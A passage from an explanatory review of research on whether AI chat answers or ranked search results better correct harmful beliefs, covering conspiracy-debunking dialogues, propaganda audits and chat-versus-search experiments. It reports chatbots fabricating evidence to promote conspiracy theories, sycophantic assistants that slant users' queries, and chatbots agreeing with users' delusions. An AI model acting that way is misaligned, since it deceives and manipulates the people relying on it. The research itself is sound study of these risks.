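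The main evidence is his own account, though, and a murderer's explanation of himself is not reliable. He may have held racist views before he searched. "First" could mean the top result or the first one he opened, and his account doesn't establish what else was on the page. Repeating the search now wouldn't settle this because, according to the SPLC, Google has since cleaned up its results. The case shows that a ranked list can be part of a path to extremism, but not how often that happens or whether a chat assistant would have challenged the claim or repeated it.

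### Whether it helps to have opposing results in view

Defenders of lists can reply that the opposing results are still there, so someone who ignores a page at first may open it later. The medical experiment by Bink and colleagues gives this some support. Participants who saw only links answered correctly 65.9% of the time, compared with 43.2% for those who also saw the faulty AI overview.

That compares an ordinary list with an answer designed to be wrong, so it can't show that lists are better than AI overviews in general. It also weakens the reply. People shown the faulty overview still had the ordinary results underneath, often with the correct answer a short scroll away, but more than half of them got the question wrong. Across the experiment, people who opened at least one result were right more often than those who opened none (62% against 40%), but many of those who opened results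 had never seen the faulty overview.

Epstein and Robertson's rankings kept every opposing page, and in most of their American experiments one of those pages ranked third or fourth. In the study by Aslett and colleagues, people who saw only very reliable sites became neither more nor less likely to believe a false story. So far, there is little sign that people benefit much from opposing results merely because they are on the page.

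A fairer test would start with people who already hold a harmful belief and change only one search result. Researchers could recruit patients with an unfounded fear of a prescribed medicine, let them search in their own words, and add a page that clearly rebuts the fear to half of the result lists. They would record who opened the page, how strongly each patient still held the belief, and whether they kept taking the medicine. If the added page made no difference, the defence of ranked lists would be much weaker. If it helped, another group could read a single AI answer based on the same pages, to test whether the benefit remains when the pages are summarised.

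A ranked list is probably at a disadvantage when someone searches for proof that their medicine is poisoning them. Forum threads and law firms' pages are likely to use the word "poisoning", while the manufacturer's leaflet uses the term "adverse reactions". A search engine that matches the person's wording may therefore rank the pages that support the fear first.

The health service page may still help someone who never opens it. A preview that said "do not stop taking this medicine suddenly" could get them to call a pharmacist before they stopped, even if it didn't change their mind about the poisoning.

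## The case that a direct answer can correct a harmful belief

A line in the search results might persuade the person with the medicine not to stop their tablets suddenly, but it can't address the metallic taste or the doctor who dismissed them. Web pages are for a general audience, while a chat assistant can respond to one person's reasons. On this view, an answer's content matters more than its format, and one well-supported reply can correct a belief that ten links can't.

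### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most of the evidence goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), published in *Science*. Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as a sense of control, which would make believers very hard to persuade with evidence. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people who believe the same theory may rely on quite different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence either of them relies on.

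In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which they knew was an AI. The conversations took about eight minutes on average. For the treatment group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

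As first published, the results showed belief falling by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% of the starting level. Belief in the first group had not significantly recovered when the researchers checked after ten days and again after two months. The method also worked on theories about Covid and about fraud in the 2020 US election. Belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

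In 2026 *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They posted corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the drop in belief is still about 20% and still lasts at least two months. The point figures above may have changed slightly. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the basic finding looks sound.

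Many conspiracy theories, such as the one about a faked moon landing, rarely hurt anyone, but researchers have begun to test the method on some that do. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that it works on antisemitic theories, which have fed prejudice for centuries. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used it in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when rumours were still forming.

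### What makes the conversations work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether a patient, polite machine that seems neutral could persuade people whatever it told them. In two experiments with 2,193 American believers, they removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| Version | What the researchers did | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
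|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Repeated the 2024 conversation | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
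| Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before people elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Repeated the 2024 conversation | 14.6 |
| Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Control | Had people chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline in the first experiment. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories and analogies. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, while the other versions made about 13, such as that the flag on the moon stood out straight because it had a rod along the top.

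Analysis of the transcripts also showed that belief fell further when the AI's opening message relied more on evidence and credible sources, while warmth and storytelling made no detectable difference. People who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic too. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz in which going through a theory's dates and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Rand described unpublished experiments in which a neutral chatbot did as well as an affirming one, and a condescending chatbot did somewhat worse.

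The results show that people can change their minds without a long or friendly conversation, but they don't rule out that manner matters. The comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the total effect. The No Facts instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the results don't show which of them matters most.

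The Single Message version matters most for the comparison with ranked lists because people read a single answer and could not respond. It still had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). But each person had first written out what they believed and why. Someone who types "is my medicine poisoning me" into Google has explained almost nothing, so an AI overview has far less to work with than a chat assistant that has been told about the metallic taste.

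### Who changes their mind

The effect appeared at every level of initial belief, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. Costello and colleagues also found that people whose friends and family largely shared the theory lowered their belief by about 7 points more than the control group did. Party, age and religion made no reliable difference.

Across the second experiment and the two from 2024 combined, people changed their beliefs by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, although people with low trust still changed theirs by nearly 11 points. People who were more willing to revise their beliefs in the light of evidence changed more, and those who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed less.

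Most believers still held their belief afterward, though. In the baseline version of the second experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. Such partial doubt about a harmful belief might lead someone to call a pharmacist, or it might not change what they do. The participants were volunteers in paid online research, better educated and less religious than Americans in general. They did not know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, which makes the sample more convincing, but the most committed believers may not join such studies.

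The correction may also be limited to the claim under discussion. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that people did not get better at judging new claims on their own. They would need to ask an assistant about each new claim and get a correct answer.

### How ordinary chatbots handled propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an audit published in August 2026, shows how often ordinary chatbots respond accurately to false stories. Journalists at the American public broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other was worded as if the story were true. After Russia shelled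 a historic monastery in Kyiv, for example, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

The audit's leading questions seek to confirm a belief, so it is more relevant to harmful beliefs than audits of everyday searches. In July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected AI summaries from the first three.

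NPR counted an AI reply as a debunk if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did only some of these was classed as muddled, and one that did none was a complete failure. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

In an NPR test using foreign propaganda stories, chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). The scoring was generous to the search engines, because a page passed if it had one good link anywhere, and many readers would never open that link. However, one of the four engines was Yandex, which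 is Russian. If it accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed at the same rate as the chatbots.

AI summaries did worse than both chatbot replies and ordinary links. They debunked most of the stories, but left them unchallenged more often than the links did. Their quality varied widely by product. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Chatbot replies and AI summaries are both single answers, so the format alone can't explain why only the chatbot replies did better than the links.

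Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. But useful context can come too late in a response. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

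A lack of reliable coverage may weaken a chatbot's answers much as it weakens search results. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack and other researchers in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no fact-checker had.

Other audits give similar or worse results. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The Decoder reports that a year before NPR's audit, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated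 false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% in 2024. Over the same period, the chatbots gained live web search and stopped refusing questions.

### From the experiment to everyday use

The conspiracy experiments are an imperfect guide to everyday use because the researchers instructed the AI to argue against the belief. The Just-the-Facts version partly addresses this problem, since it worked without an instruction to persuade, although the AI still had to supply counterarguments. NPR's audit addresses it better, because those chatbots usually corrected falsehoods without being told to, even when the question was worded as if the falsehood were true.

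But those testers asked single questions about public events and had no stake in the answers. A frightened person may argue back for an hour, and chatbots have sometimes come to agree with users' delusions. The facts may also be harder to find. An assistant can look up how the Apollo flag worked, but it can't examine the person with the medicine or test their tablets, so even a correct explanation of the metallic taste doesn't settle what is happening in that person's body.

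The audit also didn't measure how the chatbots' replies affected readers. A believer may be unmoved by a correct reply, or may dismiss it and try another chatbot. The conspiracy experiments partly fill this gap by showing that believers respond to relevant evidence when they read it. But neither kind of study followed believers who took their own questions to an ordinary chatbot. The experiments also compared the AI with a chat about topics such as firefighters or cats and dogs rather than with a page of links, so they can't show that an answer corrects people better than a list does. A separate UK trial compares chatbots with search directly.

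### Using the same power to spread a falsehood

If facts change minds, invented facts might too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

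| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the truth was not consistently more persuasive than falsehood when the AI was free to lie. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

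Telling the AI to use only accurate claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but barely affected how well it debunked them. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and it often argued against it. When it did comply, it could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A reply to the person with the medicine could mislead in the same way by listing real side effects and a real contaminated batch of another drug without saying how rare such things are. Checking each claim against its source, as Xu and colleagues did with AI overviews, would not reveal that such a reply was misleading.

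Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the results for the other three show that companies don't always do so.

Defenders of direct answers can cite other results from the same experiments. When the first model argued against a theory, 16% of people shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Debunking also changed what people were willing to post on social media much more than promotion did. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, and the person who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory dropped to 10%.

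These participants were undecided, so the results don't show how far an AI could strengthen a belief that someone already holds. They were also corrected straight away, unlike a person misled at home. In the first two experiments, people thought the AI that promoted the theory made stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the AI that debunked it, so people misled this way may have little reason to look for a second opinion.

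## Whether chat hardens opinions more than search

The conspiracy experiments had no search group. Two other experiments compared chat with search, and their results seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that people using chat asked more one-sided questions than people using a ranked list, and then judged new articles on the topic more one-sidedly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found almost no difference in how well the two groups told true political claims from false ones.

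Differences in what the two teams measured explain much of the conflict between their results. An opinion can harden in several ways. For example, a person may move further towards one end of a scale, or may keep the same position but become less willing to accept the other side. Neither team detected a difference between chat and search in how far people's stated opinions moved. The signs of hardening all come from measures that only Sharma's team used.

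The models in both experiments are now old. Sharma's team used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The UK team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from Mistral, none of which had web access.

### The same documents in a list and in a chat

For their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 115 Americans and gave each one of three policy questions: whether the government should provide universal health care, cancel student loan debt, or fund "sanctuary cities", which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Forty people used a search engine with a ranked list, 38 used a chat assistant, and 37 used the same assistant with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents, and the researchers instructed the assistant to stay neutral.

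All participants made at least three queries and wrote a short essay. They then read two new articles, one supporting their original view and one opposing it, and rated how much they agreed with each, how much they trusted it and how extreme it seemed.

To measure confirming queries, the team labelled all 391 queries by whether they favoured the person's original view, went against it or took no side. Each person's score was:

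(queries for − queries against) ÷ all queries × 100%

Someone who asked five questions, three supporting their own view and two opposing it, would score 20%. Neutral questions count only toward the total, so someone who asked only neutral questions would score zero. The researchers who labelled the questions did not know which system each one came from.

| Measure | Ranked list | Chat | Chat with links |
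|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming-query score | 1.46% | 15.00% | 16.15% |
| Movement towards the original view (six-point scale) | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for the original view, minus those against | 35.39% | 34.77% | 34.83% |
| Extra agreement with the agreeable article (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in the agreeable article (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

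The rise from 1.46% to 15% amounts to few questions per person, because people in the chat groups typed only about 3.5 queries each. A score of 15% means roughly one extra confirming question for every two people.

In chat, people wrote longer and more opinionated messages than they would type into a search box. One complained that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking their question. Sharma and colleagues think this happens because chat feels like talking to someone.

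The score also misses what list users click after typing a query, which is where they mostly favoured their own side. On average they opened 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that didn't, which fits people's tendency to choose results they agree with in ordinary search. Chat users had no articles to choose between, but they spent about 117 seconds reading replies that agreed with them and 79 seconds on replies that disagreed.

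The article ratings are harder to dismiss. Chat users' opinions had not moved and their essays were no more one-sided than list users', but their preference for the article that agreed with them was more than twice as large. Asking slanted questions may have made them more inclined to defend a position. It's also possible that list users had just opened several articles arguing against their views, so another one seemed less alien, while chat users had read only neutrally worded summaries. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

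Chance could also explain the results, because the team tested six hypotheses. A strict correction would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems really had the same effect) below about 0.008. The agreement result meets that threshold at 0.002, but the query result narrowly misses it at 0.01, and the trust result misses it more clearly at 0.03.

The experiment found no difference in opinions or essays, but this is also weak evidence because each group had 40 people or fewer. An experiment that small could have missed an average shift of about a third of a point in opinion, or a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the essays.

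Adding links to the assistant's replies made no detectable difference to any of these results, probably because people rarely used them. They clicked an average of 0.43 links per session, so most readers in this experiment didn't use the choice of sources that designers often say links restore.

### When the assistant takes the user's side

The first experiment tested a neutral assistant, the mildest case. In the second, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants an assistant slanted either toward or against their view. To create the slant, they removed documents that argued for the other side, kept the neutral ones and instructed GPT-4 to favor the chosen side. They used the 75 chat users from the first experiment as the neutral group.

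| Measure | Agreeing assistant | Neutral assistant | Opposing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming-query score | 42.92% | 15.57% | 12.33% |
| Movement towards the original view (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Essay sentences for the original view, minus those against | 51.69% | 34.79% | 15.58% |
| Extra agreement with the agreeable article (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
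| Extra trust in the agreeable article (five-point scale) | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Participants typed their first query before seeing any reply, so the assistant's slant can only have affected the later ones. The rise from about 16% to 43% therefore suggests a loop in which a question gets a reply that favours the participant's view, and that reply prompts a question that favours it more. Some of these later queries may have been less deliberate than the score implies. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, which sounds like accepting an offer. But a person who keeps accepting such offers still ends up reading one side.

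This was also the only version of chat that seemed to move opinions further in the direction they already leaned. The shift was about a quarter of a point after three or four questions, but the difference from the neutral assistant was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

People did not rate the assistant that agreed with them as significantly more slanted than the neutral one, but they did notice when the assistant opposed them. The first finding is more worrying for someone with a harmful belief, since a reader who sees no slant has no reason to discount it.

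The opposing assistant had no clear effect on people's queries or opinions. It made their essays more balanced, but the difference from the neutral group was only borderline, and they may have just been writing about the material in front of them.

The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so only the comparison between the agreeing and opposing assistants is fully randomised. The gap in confirming queries between those two groups was about 30 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance.

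### Political facts in a UK trial

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 adults just after the 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. They then ran a trial to test how such use affects people's grasp of the facts.

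In the main comparison, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid. One true statement was that vaccines may have prevented as many as 15 million deaths worldwide, and one false statement was that getting vaccinated makes a person more likely to die. Participants researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, and then rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control for how far ratings drifted without research.

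Research helped people tell true statements from false ones, widening the gap in agreement between the two by 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between chat and search was 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13), where a positive number favours chat.

The model's units can be roughly converted to points on the seven-point scale. Across ratings made before and after research, people rated true statements about one point higher than false ones, a gap of 0.67 in the model's units. By this conversion, research widened the gap by about 0.4 of a point, and chat widened it by about 0.03 of a point more than search did.

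The team found similarly small differences between chat and search in trust (0.026), political opinions (0.02) and a measure they called extremism (0.004). Chat users finished their research in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

In further tests with 1,711 people, the researchers compared ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. They gave the sycophantic version ten of the user's political beliefs and told it to be "as sycophantic as possible". They told the persuasive version to argue for a randomly chosen side using only accurate information. Neither change seemed to make a difference, as the altered versions differed from the ordinary one by 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.12).

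### Whether the UK trial shows that chat and search are equal

A difference close to zero can mean that two things are equal or that the study was too imprecise to tell them apart. To distinguish these cases, researchers can decide beforehand which differences would be too small to matter. Luettgau and colleagues set this range at −0.05 to 0.05, reported that their interval "fully encloses" it, and took this as support for their finding of no difference.

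The usual rule is the reverse. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, researchers may accept "no difference" only if the whole interval lies inside the negligible range. They reject it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise they remain undecided. An interval from −0.09 to 0.13 extends past both ends of the range, so the result is undecided, as are the results for the sycophantic and persuasive versions. Reversing the rule would also reward bad studies, because a study with fewer people has a wider interval, which more easily encloses any range.

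The trial was too small to show that the difference is negligible. Its interval would have to fit inside the negligible range, but the interval is 0.22 wide and the range is only 0.10 wide. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, the trial would have needed at least (0.22 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 4.8 times as many people, or about 5,500, even if the true difference were exactly zero.

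The trial doesn't settle whether chat or search informs voters better, but it makes a large difference unlikely. At the unfavourable end of the interval, chat would have reduced the benefit of doing research by about a third, or around 0.13 of a point on the seven-point scale, and at the other end it would have increased the benefit by half. The trial is good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave the average voter worse informed than before. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports "little evidence" of such harm. This wording is more cautious than the claim of equal effectiveness in the title of the trial's paper, and easier to defend.

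Some of the statements may also have made the comparison less clear. One statement listed as false says that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but some researchers have argued this. A participant who looked it up and found them would have become more accurate but scored lower. Errors of this kind tend to make any two methods look alike.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

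The main reason is the outcome each study measured. Sharma and colleagues compared each person's final view with that person's starting view, whereas Luettgau and colleagues averaged over everyone, whatever they had believed at first. An average can hide hardening. If one participant who favours immigration comes to favour it more, and another who opposes it comes to oppose it more by the same amount, both have hardened but the average has not moved.

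The UK team's extremism measure doesn't show whether opinions hardened. It counted only people whose opinions crossed the middle of the scale, so it missed anyone who went from mild to total agreement. The team also put the middle at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a neutral answer of 4 counted as agreement.

The tasks differed as well. UK participants rated factual statements, such as how many migrants arrived in 2023, and then researched the same topics. Because such questions have factual answers, slanted wording may do little harm. Whether sanctuary cities deserve federal money is a matter of opinion, and writing an essay on it gives people a reason to collect arguments for their own side.

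This may also explain why an agreeing assistant mattered so much in one experiment and so little in the other. A sycophantic GPT-4o could flatter someone's opinions on immigration and still give the right figures. Sharma's agreeing assistant no longer had any documents that argued against the user, so it combined flattery with missing evidence. The team never tested the two separately, so it is unclear which one caused the effect.

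The UK comparison had ten times as many people, but it can't overturn the smaller experiment's finding about queries because Luettgau and colleagues did not report how people worded their questions. Even so, the true effect of chat on queries may well be smaller than 15 percentage points, since striking results from small experiments often shrink when others repeat them.

Length of use doesn't separate the two experiments, since each took place in a single sitting. Sharma's participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole study, including the questionnaires, and the UK participants spent slightly less on research alone. Neither experiment could detect an effect that builds up over weeks, which is the main concern in the experiments on sycophancy.

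The search groups also differed somewhat. Sharma's team built a search engine that showed only a list of results. The UK participants used ordinary search engines, most of which now show AI-written summaries, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. If some participants read those summaries, the UK trial partly compared one kind of single answer with another.

Both experiments asked about politics and policy, and neither tested delusions, self-harm or private fears like that of the person who thinks their medicine is poisoning them. A few of the UK statements express harmful beliefs, such as the one about vaccines and dying, but the overall result averages them with claims about prison numbers and solar farms. Sharma's finding about queries seems more likely than the UK result to apply to private fears, because a frightened person has a lot to explain and chat lets them explain it at length.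 But they might type something just as slanted into a search box, in which case chat would add little.

### Newer comparisons

The closest thing to a repeat with a recent model is *Search or Chat?* by Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026). They assigned 194 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot running gpt-5-mini to look into one of four familiar debates: school uniforms, vegetarianism, banning bottled water, or whether social media is good for society. Like Sharma's team, they compared each person's final opinion with their initial one.

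Opinions strengthened for 16.3% of chat users and 17.7% of search users. They weakened for about 12% of each group and stayed the same for around two-thirds. Certainty was practically identical (4.37 and 4.36 out of 5), and so was trust in the information. Chat users came up with as many new arguments as search users and reasoned about them equally well, but they spent longer on the task, about eight minutes compared with five and a half.

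This is the most direct evidence against the idea that chat hardens opinions. But each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment can't rule out a real difference of about ten percentage points in either direction. The opinion results were also exploratory, since the researchers designed the experiment to test learning. About two-thirds of the participants lived in South Africa, and most had degrees. Yu and colleagues did not measure how slanted the queries were or show people new articles afterwards, so their results don't conflict with the two effects that Sharma and colleagues found.

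The evidence on factual knowledge is more divided. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and felt confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from people who used Google in either learning or confidence. This matches the UK result, and the vaccine experiment covers a topic closer to beliefs that can hurt someone.

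*The News with ChatGPT*, an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, suggests the opposite. Participants who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more than those who used Google News, but they were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly when they used a conversational chatbot. People who feel better informed are unlikely to check what they read, even if they have become easier to mislead.

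The format may not be the cause, however. The same researchers ran more than 80,000 political queries through both systems and found that GPT-4o returned less relevant and more controversial articles. Readers might have done just as badly with a plain list of those articles. Sharma's team avoided this problem by giving every group the same documents, which is a good reason to take their small experiment seriously.

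Two newer studies of how people word queries suggest that the pattern is not limited to GPT-4. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) gave people menus and filters, a chat assistant, or both, and had them choose a live event in New York from a catalogue of several thousand. The chat users could not see what kinds of event were available, so they asked for what they imagined was there. They searched too narrowly, often asked for things the catalogue didn't contain, and tended to settle for one of the first suggestions.

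The results did not differ significantly between gpt-4.1-mini and the much newer gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4. People who had both chat and filters did about as well as those who had only filters, so the problem seems to come from removing the filters rather than from adding a chatbot. Choosing a concert is very different from holding a harmful belief, but in both cases people who can ask only about what they already have in mind face a similar problem.

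*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), co-written by one of Sharma's co-authors, tested longer use. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI overviews removed, and kept a diary. They described opening with a narrow question in 32 of 98 diary entries about ChatGPT, but in only 5 of 140 about Google. For example, a Google user might look up how much protein a balanced diet needs, while a ChatGPT user might give their height, weight and activity level and ask what they should eat.

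A few people's habits could account for much of the gap in these counts, because only 14 of the 40 people who started in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished, and each supplied several entries. A narrow question also doesn't necessarily favour what the person already believes, since telling a chatbot one's weight, for example, doesn't favour any view of protein.

The diaries also describe a participant who asked ChatGPT a broad question about nutrients and got a personalised plan, because it had kept their details from the day before. A 20-minute experiment would miss this carryover between days. Memory like this can slant the answer to a neutral question. If the person with the medicine described their fear of poisoning on Monday and asked for a plain list of side effects on Tuesday, the reply might still focus on poisoning.

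## Whether people trust and check a wrong answer

Experiments comparing chat with search have mostly used accurate assistants, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to errors. The formats should differ most when the prominent answer is wrong, because someone reading a single answer has to suspect a problem before checking it. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a system's wrong answer.

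### A wrong snippet above ordinary results

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments led by Markus Bink at the University of Regensburg in Germany. The earliest, *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022), asked 96 people in the UK whether four medical treatments work, including melatonin for jet lag and sealants for tooth decay. Participants answered each question, looked at a page of search results, and answered again. Every participant saw four kinds of page. One had ten ordinary results. The other three had nine ordinary results below a featured snippet that was correct, wrong, or the opposite of the participant's first answer.

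| Page | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Snippet opposing the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 |

The wrong snippet nearly halved the share of correct answers, even though each page had a balance of sources on both sides. People were exactly as confident after seeing the wrong snippet as after seeing the correct one, so they couldn't tell from their confidence that they had been misled.

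The published significance tests appear to count each person ten times, once for every result they rated, which makes small changes look more certain than they are. If each person is counted once, the test results imply that 33 of the 96 people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the wrong snippet and 4 switched the other way, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. After seeing correct snippets, 24 people switched to the right answer and 10 switched away from it, which is weaker but still fairly good evidence. The small declines on the other two pages could easily be due to chance.

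By the same rough reconstruction, about 36 people already had the wrong answer when they saw the wrong snippet, and only 4 of them gave it up. Of the 29 who had the wrong answer before seeing ten ordinary results, 10 gave it up. A prominent answer that agrees with a false medical belief may therefore make people less likely to give up the belief, although these numbers are small.

Snippets could also change people's minds. When the snippet opposed their answer, 52 of the 96 switched, compared with 24 after ten ordinary results. But 29 of those 52 switched to the wrong answer, so people followed the snippet whether it was right or wrong. Most knew little about the treatments, and those who were less confident at the start switched more readily. Someone convinced that their medicine is poisoning them would probably be harder to sway with an opposing snippet than these participants were.

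Participants rated snippets as more credible than an ordinary result at the top of the page (7.8 against 6.5 on an 11-point scale). They rated the wrong snippets above the correct ones, but each question had only one of each, so the wrong passages may have been better written. Participants couldn't open any of the pages, which removed the most obvious way of checking.

### Adopting a snippet's side and its reasons

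In their 2023 experiment, Bink and colleagues let people open the pages and chose topics with no correct answer: whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist, and whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The 182 participants, who had neutral or mild views, each saw a snippet that argued for one side, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides.

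Participants' opinions shifted toward the snippet's position, by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale when it was in favour and by 0.28 points when it was against. Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and about half of their clicks went to the page the snippet came from.

The researchers also sorted people's reasons into seven types. For example, an argument that uniforms raise grades is about what works, while an argument that they reinforce gender and racial inequality is about fairness. Of 99 people who had not already given the snippet's type of reason, 32% gave it after searching. The researchers compared this with the roughly 14% (one in seven) they would expect if people picked types at random.

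That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. People don't pick reasons at random, some gave more than one, and the ordinary results may have contained the same type of reason. A group that saw the same page without a snippet would have been a better baseline. The shift in opinion is more convincing evidence because it comes from comparing people who saw opposite snippets.

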